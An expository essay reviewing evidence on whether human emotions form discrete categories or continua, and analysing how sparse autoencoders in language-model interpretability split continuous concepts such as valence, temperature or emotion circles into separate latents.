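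Merging a general sample with a diagnosed one can make a continuous trait look categorical. Toffalini and colleagues simulated a single normally distributed trait and gave a diagnosis to anyone above the 99th percentile. They drew 1,000 people from the general population and added 1,000 who had the diagnosis. Over 1,000 simulations, the CCFI had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80, wrongly indicating a category. Without the added cases, the median was 0.47, which leans only slightly towards a continuum. Gaussian mixture models also consistently fitted the merged samples better with two components than with one.

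Emotion researchers risk the same error if they collect only the most frightening and the most joyful films. The taxometric reviews give some reason to expect continua in psychology generally, but they are weak evidence about emotion. Autism and ADHD are lasting conditions, while fear may last seconds. Most taxometric procedures also test for a single boundary, whereas a list of basic emotions implies many.

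### Clusters in reported feelings

The most influential set of emotional stimuli comes from Cowen and Keltner's *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017). They collected 2,185 short videos and had 853 people rate them. Some participants each watched 30 clips and marked which of 34 emotion words applied to their experience. Others each watched 12 clips and rated them on 14 nine-point scales, including valence, arousal and safety.

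The videos reliably elicited 27 varieties of reported emotion, and emotion words captured people's reports better than rating scales such as valence and dominance did. These varieties, the "27 categories" of the paper's title, were distinguishable, but their boundaries were fuzzy, so they did not form separate clusters. The clips formed gradients from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust, and from calmness through aesthetic appreciation to awe. Ratings on the scales changed smoothly along these gradients.

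Averaging viewers' responses makes those gradients harder to interpret. If half of a clip's viewers choose "fear" and half choose "horror", the clip falls midway between the two. This could happen because every viewer felt a blend, or because some felt only fear and others only horror. A smooth arrangement of clips could therefore hide sharper differences between individual experiences.

Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, reanalysed these ratings. They first used a method designed for finding topics in documents, treating each clip as a document and the emotion words as its vocabulary. If a few groups of words accounted for the ratings, the model's error should have reached a clear minimum at that number of groups. It didn't, so they concluded that the 34 words could not reliably be reduced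 to a smaller set of separable clusters. This result seems to bear more on how many dimensions the ratings need than on how the clips are spread along them. It is compatible with Cowen and Keltner's high count, and it doesn't show whether there are gaps between the clips.

In their second, more relevant analysis, Azari and colleagues labelled each clip with its highest-rated emotion and kept the nine emotions common enough to analyse, which left 908 clips. A neural network given only the average ratings on the 14 scales chose the right label 47% of the time, against 11% by chance. A Gaussian mixture model of the same ratings found three clusters instead of nine. One contained clips labelled adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. Azari and colleagues also concluded that people agreed on a single emotion for only 41.6% of the clips, but that figure is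 the share of clips in the nine common categories. They would have excluded a clip that everyone called "joy" if few other clips had the same label.

Han and Adolphs compared three sources of emotion in *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life*. They used 150 short stories, 998 of Cowen and Keltner's videos and 12,861 reports, collected between 2020 and early 2021, of how people felt when surveyed. After dropping unreliable scales, they had 23 ratings for each story and video and 18 for each everyday experience. The scales included names of basic emotions, valence, arousal and properties such as how persistent a feeling was.

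Han and Adolphs applied the dip test to the distances between pairs. The distances for the videos and for the everyday experiences were each consistent with a single peak (p = 0.992 and 0.995). Those for the stories had two peaks, probably because the writers had aimed for roughly equal numbers of positive and negative emotions. None of the three showed the many peaks that a set of discrete emotions might produce. A test on distances can miss moderately separated clusters, as the 23-scale example suggests. This is less of a concern here than with 23 unrelated scales, because three factors accounted for about four-fifths of the common variance in the stories and videos.

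Other analyses gave similar results. Han and Adolphs ran k-means with the number of clusters set to the number of emotions the original researchers had intended, 20 for the stories and 30 for the videos, and compared the resulting groups with the intended labels. The adjusted Rand index was 0.24 for the stories and 0.08 for the videos. They also selected the purest examples of the six basic emotions, those scoring above 6 out of 7 on the target emotion and as low as possible on the other five. This selection should have made clusters easier to find, much as adding diagnosed patients does in taxometrics. Happiness and surprise grouped together fairly well, but the negative emotions remained mixed.

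The everyday reports also address the problem with averages, because each point was one person's ratings on one occasion, and there were still no separate clusters. But people filling in an online survey are seldom terrified or enraged, so a cluster of intense fear could exist and include too few cases to be noticed. Two emotions will also overlap if no scale measures the property that separates them.

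Together, these studies make it unlikely that reports of feeling fall into a few well-separated groups that match the basic emotions. The most likely exception is the division between pleasant and unpleasant feelings. It was the top split in all three of Han and Adolphs' hierarchical clusterings, but hierarchical clustering produces a top split even when the data are continuous.

### Clusters in the body and brain

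Reports of emotion might vary smoothly even if separate mechanisms produced them, so researchers have also looked for clusters in physical measurements. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, Katie Hoemann and colleagues describe a "fingerprints hypothesis" that each emotion has a bodily pattern distinctive enough to identify it, though the pattern may vary somewhat between instances of the same emotion.

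*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that a meta-analysis by Erika Siegel and colleagues (2018) could not confirm that emotions such as disgust, sadness and fear produce distinct patterns of physiological response. The meta-analysis found considerable variation within each emotion, which would make sense if the heart responds to what a person is about to do. Azari and colleagues point out that the heart pumps more blood when someone prepares to run but not when they freeze, and people do both when they are afraid. The result is evidence against each emotion having its own bodily pattern, but bodily states might still form other clusters, such as one for running and one for freezing.

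Hoemann and colleagues monitored the hearts of 46 people outside the laboratory for 14 days and prompted them to describe their emotions whenever their heart rhythm changed markedly while they were still. Azari and colleagues then trained a network for each participant to predict which of that person's three most common emotion words went with each set of six cardiovascular measurements. Average accuracy was 47.1%, better than at least 95% of the results with shuffled labels. Clustering without labels gave different numbers of clusters for different people. The same emotion word appeared in several clusters, and each cluster contained several words.

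Azari and colleagues found a similar mismatch in brain scans of 16 people who imagined themselves in happy, sad or frightening scenarios. Each person completed 180 trials. A neural network trained on the labels identified the emotion in 46% of trials, against 33% by chance. Without the labels, a Gaussian mixture model found one cluster for eight participants, two for six and three for two, and none of the clusters clearly matched the emotions.

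A clustering method can miss real categories if the signal is weak. To check for this, Azari and colleagues made artificial brain data with a different pattern for each emotion and added noise. Their method recovered clusters related to the emotions even when the noise was far stronger than the signal, although at the highest noise level the match was only 40%, against 33% by chance. This is partly reassuring, but the emotions were the only source of structure in the artificial data. Real scenarios also differ in their settings, people and actions, and a clustering method may pick up those differences first. Azari and colleagues accept that the emotion categories might be real and the measurements inadequate.

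In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020) reached a conclusion more favourable to categories. They scanned five people watching 2,181 of the videos without sound, and used the earlier raters' average scores to predict activity at each point in the brain. One linear model used the 34 emotion words and another used the 14 scales. The model based on words predicted activity significantly better in 368 of 370 brain regions, and the model based on scales did so in none.

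Horikawa and colleagues also used emotion scores decoded from brain activity to identify which of two videos a person had watched. They were correct 82% of the time with the words and 69% with the scales. Because there were more words than scales, they repeated the test with random sets of 14 words, and accuracy was still 75%.

These comparisons test which vocabulary is more useful for description. The word scores were themselves graded, because each was the proportion of raters who chose that word. To examine how the brain responses were distributed, Horikawa and colleagues grouped them with k-means, using 27 clusters to match the earlier count of emotions. Responses to the clips that scored highest on entrancement, sexual desire or disgust tended to fall into a few clusters, while responses to the clips that scored highest on a scale such as valence were spread over many. Some emotions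 overlapped, such as romance and sexual desire, and fear and horror did not seem entirely separate.

This is evidence that the responses are unevenly distributed, but not that boundaries separate them. K-means would have returned 27 groups even if the responses had no gaps between them, and getting similar results with other numbers of clusters doesn't solve that problem. The procedure also used emotion ratings indirectly, because before clustering, Horikawa and colleagues selected the parts of the brain whose activity the emotion scores predicted well. In most regions, the words had predicted it better. Some clusters may also reflect what the clips show, since clips that evoke sexual desire are likely to look alike.

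Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, looked for a continuous map instead. Certain neurons in rats, called grid cells, fire when the animal reaches any of the regularly spaced points of a triangular lattice. The lattice looks the same after a 60° turn, so if a brain region represents a space this way, its activity should be more similar for two movements whose directions differ by 60° than for two that differ by 30°.

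Ma and Kragel scanned 18 people while they saw one facial expression morph into another, or read one phrase followed by another. Each change was a movement through a plane of valence and arousal, and the researchers calculated its direction from ratings made after the scan. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, activity patterns correlated at 0.080 when the directions were aligned with the supposed six-fold grid and at 0.073 when they were offset. The difference was small but statistically reliable, and tests for three-, four-, five-, seven- and eight-fold patterns showed no comparable effect. The researchers found no six-fold pattern in the entorhinal cortex, where earlier studies had found grid-like signals, although the scanner signal there was weaker.

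The result suggests that people can represent emotion concepts by their coordinates on a plane. The task may have encouraged this, because participants had to keep track of both valence and arousal and judge whether either had risen or fallen. The result also doesn't show whether emotions form clusters, since a brain could use continuous coordinates for emotions that occur in clumps.

### Why labels can succeed without clusters

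Emotion words predicted brain activity better than scales did, and classifiers recovered emotion labels from the brain, heart and ratings. Neither result requires the emotions to form clusters. For example, suppose emotional states are spread evenly around the circumplex, with no gaps, and a brain region is active only for states within a 60° arc that people call "fear". A linear model using valence and arousal can predict more activity on that side of the circle, but it can't reproduce the abrupt changes at the ends of the arc. It therefore explains only about 36% of the variance in the region's activity, while a variable for whether people would use the word "fear" explains all of it.

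In this example, valence and arousal contain all the information needed to predict the activity, but a model would have to allow for curves or thresholds to use it. The word predicts the activity better in a linear model because it marks a region of the space that the brain responds to differently. Horikawa and colleagues used linear models, so this may explain some of the advantage they found for words. Some may also come from properties that the 14 scales left out. For example, nostalgia and aesthetic appreciation could be equally pleasant and calm but differ in whether a memory is involved.

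A classifier can also accurately predict labels that divide a continuum arbitrarily, because its accuracy depends on how much information the measurement carries about the label. Suppose people's moods follow a single bell curve, and a researcher calls everyone above the average "happy" and everyone below it "sad". A physiological measure that correlates at 0.5 with mood would identify the right label about 67% of the time, against 50% by chance. A perfect measure would be right every time, even though there is no gap in the moods and most people are near the cutoff.

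Stimulus selection raises accuracy further. Azari and colleagues note that most classification studies use a few stereotypical examples of each emotion, which leaves out the ambiguous cases that would be hardest to classify. A classifier may also use features that happen to correlate with the label. For example, if most fear stimuli are films and most sadness stimuli are music, it may learn to tell films from music.

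Testing a classifier on new people and new kinds of stimuli guards against such accidents. It is also a fair test of whether an emotion has a consistent marker. Azari and colleagues report that the patterns said to identify an emotion such as fear have varied between studies, though small samples and differences in analysis may partly explain this. But even a classifier that worked for all people and stimuli would not establish a boundary between emotions, just as a rule for telling tall people from short ones can work equally well in every city although height is continuous.

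## How does a sparse autoencoder divide a continuum?

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reward the use of separate latents even when the data have no gaps. The latents may therefore be weaker evidence for separate emotion categories than they look, even though an SAE, unlike a classifier, receives no emotion labels. A line and a circle are simple examples of how training can divide continuous data.

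### A straight axis through neutral

Suppose a model represents valence along a single straight line. The unit vector u points in the pleasant direction, and a text with valence v, from −1 to 1, has the activation vector vu. A latent with direction u can reconstruct the vector for any pleasant text by taking the strength v. It would need a negative strength to reconstruct the vector for an unpleasant text, which most SAEs do not allow, so the SAE needs a second latent with direction −u. A researcher who inspects the dictionary will find one latent for pleasant text and another for unpleasant text, although the model represents valence as a single quantity.

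The SAE could avoid this by using its bias, a fixed vector that it adds to every reconstruction. If the bias is −u, the most unpleasant point, then a single latent with strength v + 1 can rebuild the whole axis. But that latent would be active on every text except the most unpleasant ones. If all valences are equally common, its average strength is 1, while two opposite latents with a bias at neutral have an average total strength of 0.5. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the strengths, is therefore lower for two latents. A penalty on the number of active latents differs less between the two solutions, because both usually have one latent active. It is still lower for the pair if many texts are exactly neutral, since neither latent is active on those texts.

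*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) solves the general case for data on a line. When the L1 penalty is weak, the best bias is the median. If more than half of the inputs sit at the variable's lowest value, the median is that value and one latent is enough. This is probably true of a property such as being in French, which most texts lack. Otherwise, the best solution has two latents that point in opposite directions. Dorrell proves that, in this idealised setting, a third latent never lowers the loss, even when the data include a clump of extreme values, such as texts about terror.

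Trained SAEs contain such pairs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Most of those active on more than 30% had a partner with nearly opposite weights. When they removed from Gemma's activations the directions covered by all the frequently active latents and trained a new SAE, it learned hardly any such latents. This suggests that the lines are present in the model's activations and that the SAE splits them into halves. The latents they could interpret tracked things like position in a sentence and part of speech, so the study doesn't show that valence is one of these lines.

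*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) removes the restriction to nonnegative strengths. Its SAE keeps the k strengths with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so one latent can represent both ends of an axis. One latent, for example, is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". In tests on four language models, the SAE rebuilt activations more accurately than standard designs at most levels of sparsity. But signed latents could create the opposite error, making two unrelated rare features look like the ends of one axis if a model stored them in opposite directions to save space.

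### A circle of emotions

Now suppose that emotional states lie on a circle of radius 1, as in a simple version of Russell's circumplex, and that an SAE has K latents with evenly spaced directions of length 1. A state that coincides with a latent's direction needs a total strength of 1. A state midway between two latents is at an angle of π/K (in radians) from each. If both are equally active, their sideways parts cancel and each contributes only cos(π/K) of its strength towards the midpoint. The total strength must therefore be

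1 / cos(π/K).

If only one latent can be active, the SAE minimizes the squared error by projecting the state onto the nearest latent. This error is largest midway between two adjacent latents, where it equals sin²(π/K).

| Latents (K) | Arc per latent | L1 cost at a midpoint | Worst squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 60° | 1.15 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 | 0.146 |
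| 12 | 30° | 1.04 | 0.067 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.02 | 0.038 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 | 0.017 |

Adding latents always helps, because it brings the cost closer to 1 and the error closer to 0, but neither reaches its limit at any finite K. A researcher with six latents might give them six emotion names, and one with twelve would need a finer vocabulary for the same circle, but neither six nor twelve is the true number of emotions.

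Dorrell's general test is that a new latent can't lower the loss once the SAE rebuilds every vector to within λ/2, where λ is the weight on the L1 penalty. Even a vector with its own latent comes out too short by that amount, because the penalty shrinks every strength. On the circle, the error at a midpoint is (λ/2)/cos(π/K), which is greater than λ/2 for every K. Adding latents therefore stops helping only because real datasets are finite, and in the extreme case every recorded vector has its own latent.

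These results describe the best possible dictionary, which a trained SAE might not reach. Dorrell derived a condition that every pair of latents in an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and found no violations among 14 million pairs in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. However, a dictionary could meet this condition without being optimal.

The positions of the latents are also partly arbitrary. If states are equally common all the way around the circle, rotating every latent by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged. Two SAEs trained on the same data could therefore put the border between "tense" and "distressed" in different places. Uneven data would favour some positions, but a dense region need not have an edge. Even a fixed dictionary may not determine which latents are active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries,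 two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same inputs.

### Common continua and rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent responded to one arc of the circle. The loss kept falling slowly as they added latents and levelled off only after they had added dozens.

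In a real model, a circle competes for latents with every other concept. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of allocation. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it when it has nᵢ latents, the SAE should divide its N latents so as to minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

An SAE needs only one latent to represent a discrete feature, which is either fully present or absent, and a second latent doesn't help. If all features were discrete, an SAE with N latents would learn the N most common ones. But adding more latents to represent a manifold can keep producing small improvements.

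Those improvements can reduce the error more than learning a new feature would. Suppose the emotion circle is present on 10% of inputs and already has 24 latents, with one active at a time. A 25th latent would reduce the average squared error on those inputs by about 0.00044, or 0.000044 over all inputs. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a latent for a new discrete feature of length 1 reduces the average error by the share of inputs on which that feature occurs. The next latent will therefore go to the circle unless the new feature occurs more than about once in 22,500 inputs.

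To see how this plays out at scale, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If α is smaller than β, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

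It is unclear whether real SAEs have this problem. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents are active in SAEs for Gemma, but tiling would distort those frequencies. They also consider a more speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on how language models improve with size. The value of 0.05 for β comes from artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions, and nobody knows how closely those resemble the shapes in a language model.

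The best reason for doubt is that their spheres were hollow, so every point had the same intensity. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis. On a plane of valence and arousal, that would mean four latents, for pleasant, unpleasant, activated and calm. Varying intensity seems more realistic for emotions, since rage is more intense than irritation. Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with nearly identical directions, and Michaud and colleagues found few of these in the SAEs they examined for Gemma, though they leave the question open.

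### What each SAE design can isolate

The effect of intensity probably depends on the SAE's design. The flat boundary of a ReLU latent can cut a narrow arc off a hollow circle. Suppose the latent's threshold makes it respond to states of intensity 1 within 15° of its direction. At intensity 2 it will respond to everything within 61°, and at intensity 0.9 it won't respond at all. A ReLU latent therefore can't stand for the same narrow range of emotions at every intensity. In a TopK SAE whose encoder has no offsets, doubling the intensity doubles every score, so the same latents stay active. A TopK SAE might therefore go on tiling where a ReLU SAE stops, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU designs. (JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, so it also has flat boundaries.)

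*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows how such differences affect which concepts an SAE can find. The researchers placed several clusters in a two-dimensional space, some near the centre and some farther out. A flat boundary can separate an outer cluster from the others but not an inner one, just as it could not separate a mild emotion from intense ones surrounding it. They scored each latent with F1, which is 1 when the latent is active on every point in a cluster and nowhere else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster and no more than about 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents scored somewhat poorly on both.

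Another limitation of TopK is that it activates the same number of latents on every input. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. A k large enough for complicated concepts will be larger than a simple concept needs, and the extra latents may divide the simple concept further.

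The researchers' own SAE design, SpaDE, gives each latent a location in activation space instead of a direction. Latents near the input are active, and their strengths sum to 1. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, but grouping inputs by which latents were active split one of the true clusters in two. Even when the data contains real categories, an SAE can divide them further in ways that do not correspond to anything in the data.

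Latents that each mark a location also work badly when several concepts are present at once. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if an activation vector is the sum of points on two manifolds, such latents cover combinations of points rather than each manifold separately. For example, a text may express an emotion and mention a temperature. Dividing each continuum into 12 regions takes 24 latents if the SAE can add directions, but 144 if it needs a location for every combination.

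### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear representation hypothesis by treating each activation vector as a sum of points on a few manifolds. A concept represented by a single direction is the special case in which the manifold is a ray. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold.

- **Capture:** a fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies (two for a circle), rebuilds every point.
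- **Shattering:** each latent responds to its own stretch, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** several latents are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of latents is much larger than the shape requires.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. The 24-latent circle with one latent active at a time is an example of shattering.

Their subspace recovery theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions. The dictionary must contain k latents whose directions span exactly that space, and the SAE must rebuild points on the manifold with an error of at most λ. Finally, the dot product of any two directions in the dictionary must be smaller in absolute value than

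1 / (2k − 1).

If all these conditions hold, those k latents can reconstruct every point on the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ.

For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so any two latents must lie along lines at least 70.5° apart. Neighbours among 12 evenly spaced latents have a dot product of 0.87, which exceeds the limit. Opposite latents, such as the pleasant and unpleasant pair, also exceed it, because their dot product of −1 has an absolute value of 1. SAEs with nonnegative strengths tend to learn such pairs, so the theorem probably doesn't apply to many trained dictionaries.

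The theorem also assumes that the right k latents are already in the dictionary, and does not show that training will find them. It applies to an idealised procedure that picks latents one at a time and may give them negative strengths, not to the SAE's own encoder. With nonnegative strengths, two latents can reconstruct only points in the wedge between their directions, so a full circle around the bias requires at least three.

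### Forty-eight artificial manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues then tested SAEs on data with a known structure. They used eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, for a total of 48 manifolds, and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million data points and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

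They measured capture by choosing the few latents whose directions best matched a manifold and calculating how much of its variation those latents could reconstruct. When too few latents were active, the SAE shared them among unrelated manifolds and shattered each shape. With an intermediate number, compact groups of latents captured the shapes. With more, the representation of each point was diluted across redundant active latents.

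The best number of active latents is harder to determine. The measure of capture peaked at around four, which seems low, because four of these shapes together occupy about ten dimensions on average. But groups of latents that were active together were clearest at 8 to 16. The same manifolds can appear as a few coordinates or as many separate detectors, depending on a setting the researcher chooses.

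### Five SAE designs on Llama

For a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries. They trained SAEs of five designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). Each dictionary had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The main analysis covered SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

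The researchers examined nine concepts: colour, temperature, age, geography, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. For several of these, they filled in a template, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", with many values. The activation vectors formed smooth shapes, including a circle for days and a helix for years. Moving an activation vector along the temperature curve gradually changed the probabilities Llama gave to words ranging from "freezing" to "burning", so the order along the curve affects the model's output.

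None of the SAE designs generally achieved compact capture. As the researchers allowed more latents, the share of a manifold's variance that the SAE could explain kept rising until there were many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, and then levelled off. They classify this as dilution. The result is an average over manifolds and designs, so an SAE might still have captured an individual manifold more compactly.

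Latents had smooth, overlapping ranges. On the manifold of years, some responded to the final digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. For days of the week, the borders between latents had the shapes that each SAE's design favours.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of this work from Goodfire, the interpretability company where the researchers did it, describes two latents from the temperature manifold. One, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end, and the other, labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments", at the opposite end. Each label fits the texts that activate its latent, but neither mentions a temperature scale, so someone who saw only the labels could take them for separate topics.

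The experiment is strong evidence that SAEs can divide a continuum in a real language model. It is weaker evidence about emotion, because political bias was the only clearly value-laden concept among the nine. The templates also used closely spaced values, such as one age after another, so the absence of gaps partly reflects the choice of inputs. If emotion concepts form clusters in a model, some latents may follow real boundaries between them.

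### What survives in the code

Dividing a manifold among latents doesn't destroy its geometry. If an SAE reconstructs each of two activation vectors to within a distance ε, the distance between the reconstructions differs from the original distance by at most 2ε. The reconstructions depend only on the code and the fixed dictionary, so any geometry they preserve must also be in the code.

Suppose two neighbouring latents on the circle point to 0° and 30°, and their strengths on some text are 0.68 and 0.35. Adding the two directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, gives a state of intensity 1 at 10°. The first latent alone would be ambiguous, because a strength of 0.68 could mean a mild state in exactly its direction or a stronger one to either side. The error in the table measures the information lost when only one latent may be active.

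Bhalla and colleagues also found that different SAEs can capture the same manifold but divide it differently. Latents from SAEs of different designs had only weakly matching directions, but their patterns of activity matched closely when compared only on inputs from one manifold. In the artificial data, the researchers could rebuild all eight kinds of shape from groups of latents found without using the true labels.

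An SAE can reconstruct activations well overall and still lose a particular concept. If it explains 85% of the variance, it leaves out 15%, and a subtle difference between guilt and shame could account for much less than that. A researcher would have to measure the error on texts that range from guilt to shame to know whether the SAE's code preserves the difference.

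## When a sparse autoencoder splits a concept, are the parts real categories?

Suppose a small SAE has one latent for frightened text, and a larger SAE trained on the same model has three, for physical danger, social embarrassment and worry about the future. The model may represent three distinct kinds of fear, or the larger SAE may have divided one continuous range of fear into three parts. The labels and the most strongly activating texts would look much the same in both cases, so we need other evidence to tell which is true.

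### Splitting and absorption

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described feature splitting in 2023. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model, and the smallest had one latent for base64, a format that writes computer data as strings of letters and digits. A larger SAE had three, one mostly for digits, one mostly for letters, and one for strings that encode readable text. These parts are probably real categories, because a character is either a digit or a letter, and a string either encodes readable text or doesn't. There is no equally clear reason to expect a boundary between embarrassment and worry.

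A year later, David Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, in which a broad latent stays at zero on some inputs it should cover because a narrower latent covers them instead. While looking for latents that detect a word's first letter, they found one that was active on words beginning with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction already included the information that the word begins with S.

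The sparsity penalty encourages absorption whenever one property implies another. Suppose every frightened text is also unpleasant. Let p and f be perpendicular unit vectors, where p represents unpleasantness and f represents whatever else distinguishes fear. An unpleasant text without fear has the activation vector p, and a frightened text has p + f.

| Directions in the dictionary | Active latents on a frightened text | Total strength |
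|---|---|---|
| p and f | 2 | 2.00 |
| p and (p + f)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every text perfectly, but training favours the one with the merged direction because it is sparser. In that dictionary, the "unpleasant" latent is zero on frightened texts, although those texts are fully unpleasant. Its direction still overlaps with the merged direction, with a dot product of 0.71, but someone who noticed only that the two latents are never active together might wrongly conclude that the model treats fear and unpleasantness as separate categories.

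Absorption also makes it harder to tell whether evaluation and description are separable in a concept such as cruelty. An SAE could merge a general "bad" direction and some descriptive directions into a single "cruelty" latent, so the concept would look fused even though the model's representation had separable parts.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe both effects by treating a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. They prove that one ReLU latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate the concept's examples from all the others. Several latents that must all be active together can match more complicated shapes. But they fail if outside examples lie in the middle of the concept's own, as frightened texts might among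 "unpleasant but not frightened" ones, and further splitting does not help in that case.

Even if a feature matches a concept exactly, that doesn't show that a gap separates the concept from its neighbors, since a classifier can also perfectly predict labels that divide a continuum in two.

### Do different dictionaries find the same parts?

If the parts were categories in the model, one might expect every SAE to find the same ones. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that were identical except for the random seed, which determines their starting weights. Only about 30% of latents had a close match in an SAE with a different seed when the SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B. Latents matched less often across seeds in TopK SAEs than in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

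Continuous concepts could cause some of this disagreement, because an SAE that divides an evenly populated circle can put its borders anywhere. But two training runs may also learn different sets of rare features, or divide a hierarchy of real categories at different levels. The 30% is therefore good evidence that many latents depend on the method, but only weak evidence that the underlying concepts are continuous.

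Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds is also hard to interpret. Suppose two SAEs each have 12 latents evenly spaced around a circle, and one set is offset from the other by 15°. Each latent's direction has a dot product of 0.97 with that of its nearest counterpart, so a comparison of directions would count the two as the same latent, even though the arcs they cover overlap by only half.

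Patrick Leask and colleagues asked in the same year whether latents are canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some were finer versions of latents the small SAE already had, but others added information it had missed, which showed that the small dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of another SAE's latents and found that even latents in large dictionaries could be broken down. For example, a latent for Einstein split into more general ones, including latents for scientists, Germany and famous people.

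These results make it hard to treat any one dictionary as the model's own list of concepts. They are weaker evidence about categories, which don't need to be indivisible. Einstein, for example, is a distinct person no matter how many general properties describe him. The second SAE also has the same biases as the first, so its parts are no more certain to be basic.

Bart Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs partly to reduce splitting and absorption. The first few latents must rebuild the activation vectors on their own, a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. In the example above, if one of the smaller groups contained only the "unpleasant" latent, that latent would have to be active on frightened texts, because leaving it at zero would raise the squared error from 1 to 2. Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption and splitting than in standard SAEs,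 though the reconstructions were somewhat less accurate.

This makes broad latents more trustworthy, but it doesn't reveal where a concept has internal boundaries, if it has any. The researcher chooses the number and sizes of the nested dictionaries, so the levels of the hierarchy do not come from the data. The five designs that Bhalla and colleagues tried on Llama included Matryoshka, and none of them generally captured continuous concepts compactly.

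A sensible label is weaker evidence than agreement between dictionaries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs, probes and other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, so it found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

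The SAE result may arise because text already consists of sparse, recurring elements, which a random network preserves. If so, separate latents for embarrassment and worry might reflect differences in vocabulary rather than anything the model learned. Repeating an emotion analysis on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of a split depends on training.

### Position as a set of states

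Some researchers argue that networks use discrete features even for quantities that vary continuously. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses a three-dimensional object into vectors, each belonging to one point on the object, and rebuilds the object from them. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 512 latents on vectors from 53,000 objects, with an average of eight latents active per vector.

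Three coordinates are enough to specify a point's position, and the points are spread fairly evenly through space. But most latents were active in one or more bands along an axis and inactive elsewhere.

An SAE could produce such stripes by dividing a continuum among its latents. The form of the input may also contribute. Dora-VAE receives each position as a positional encoding, usually made of sine and cosine waves, and a latent that responds to the peaks of a wave will form regular stripes even if the points are evenly spread.

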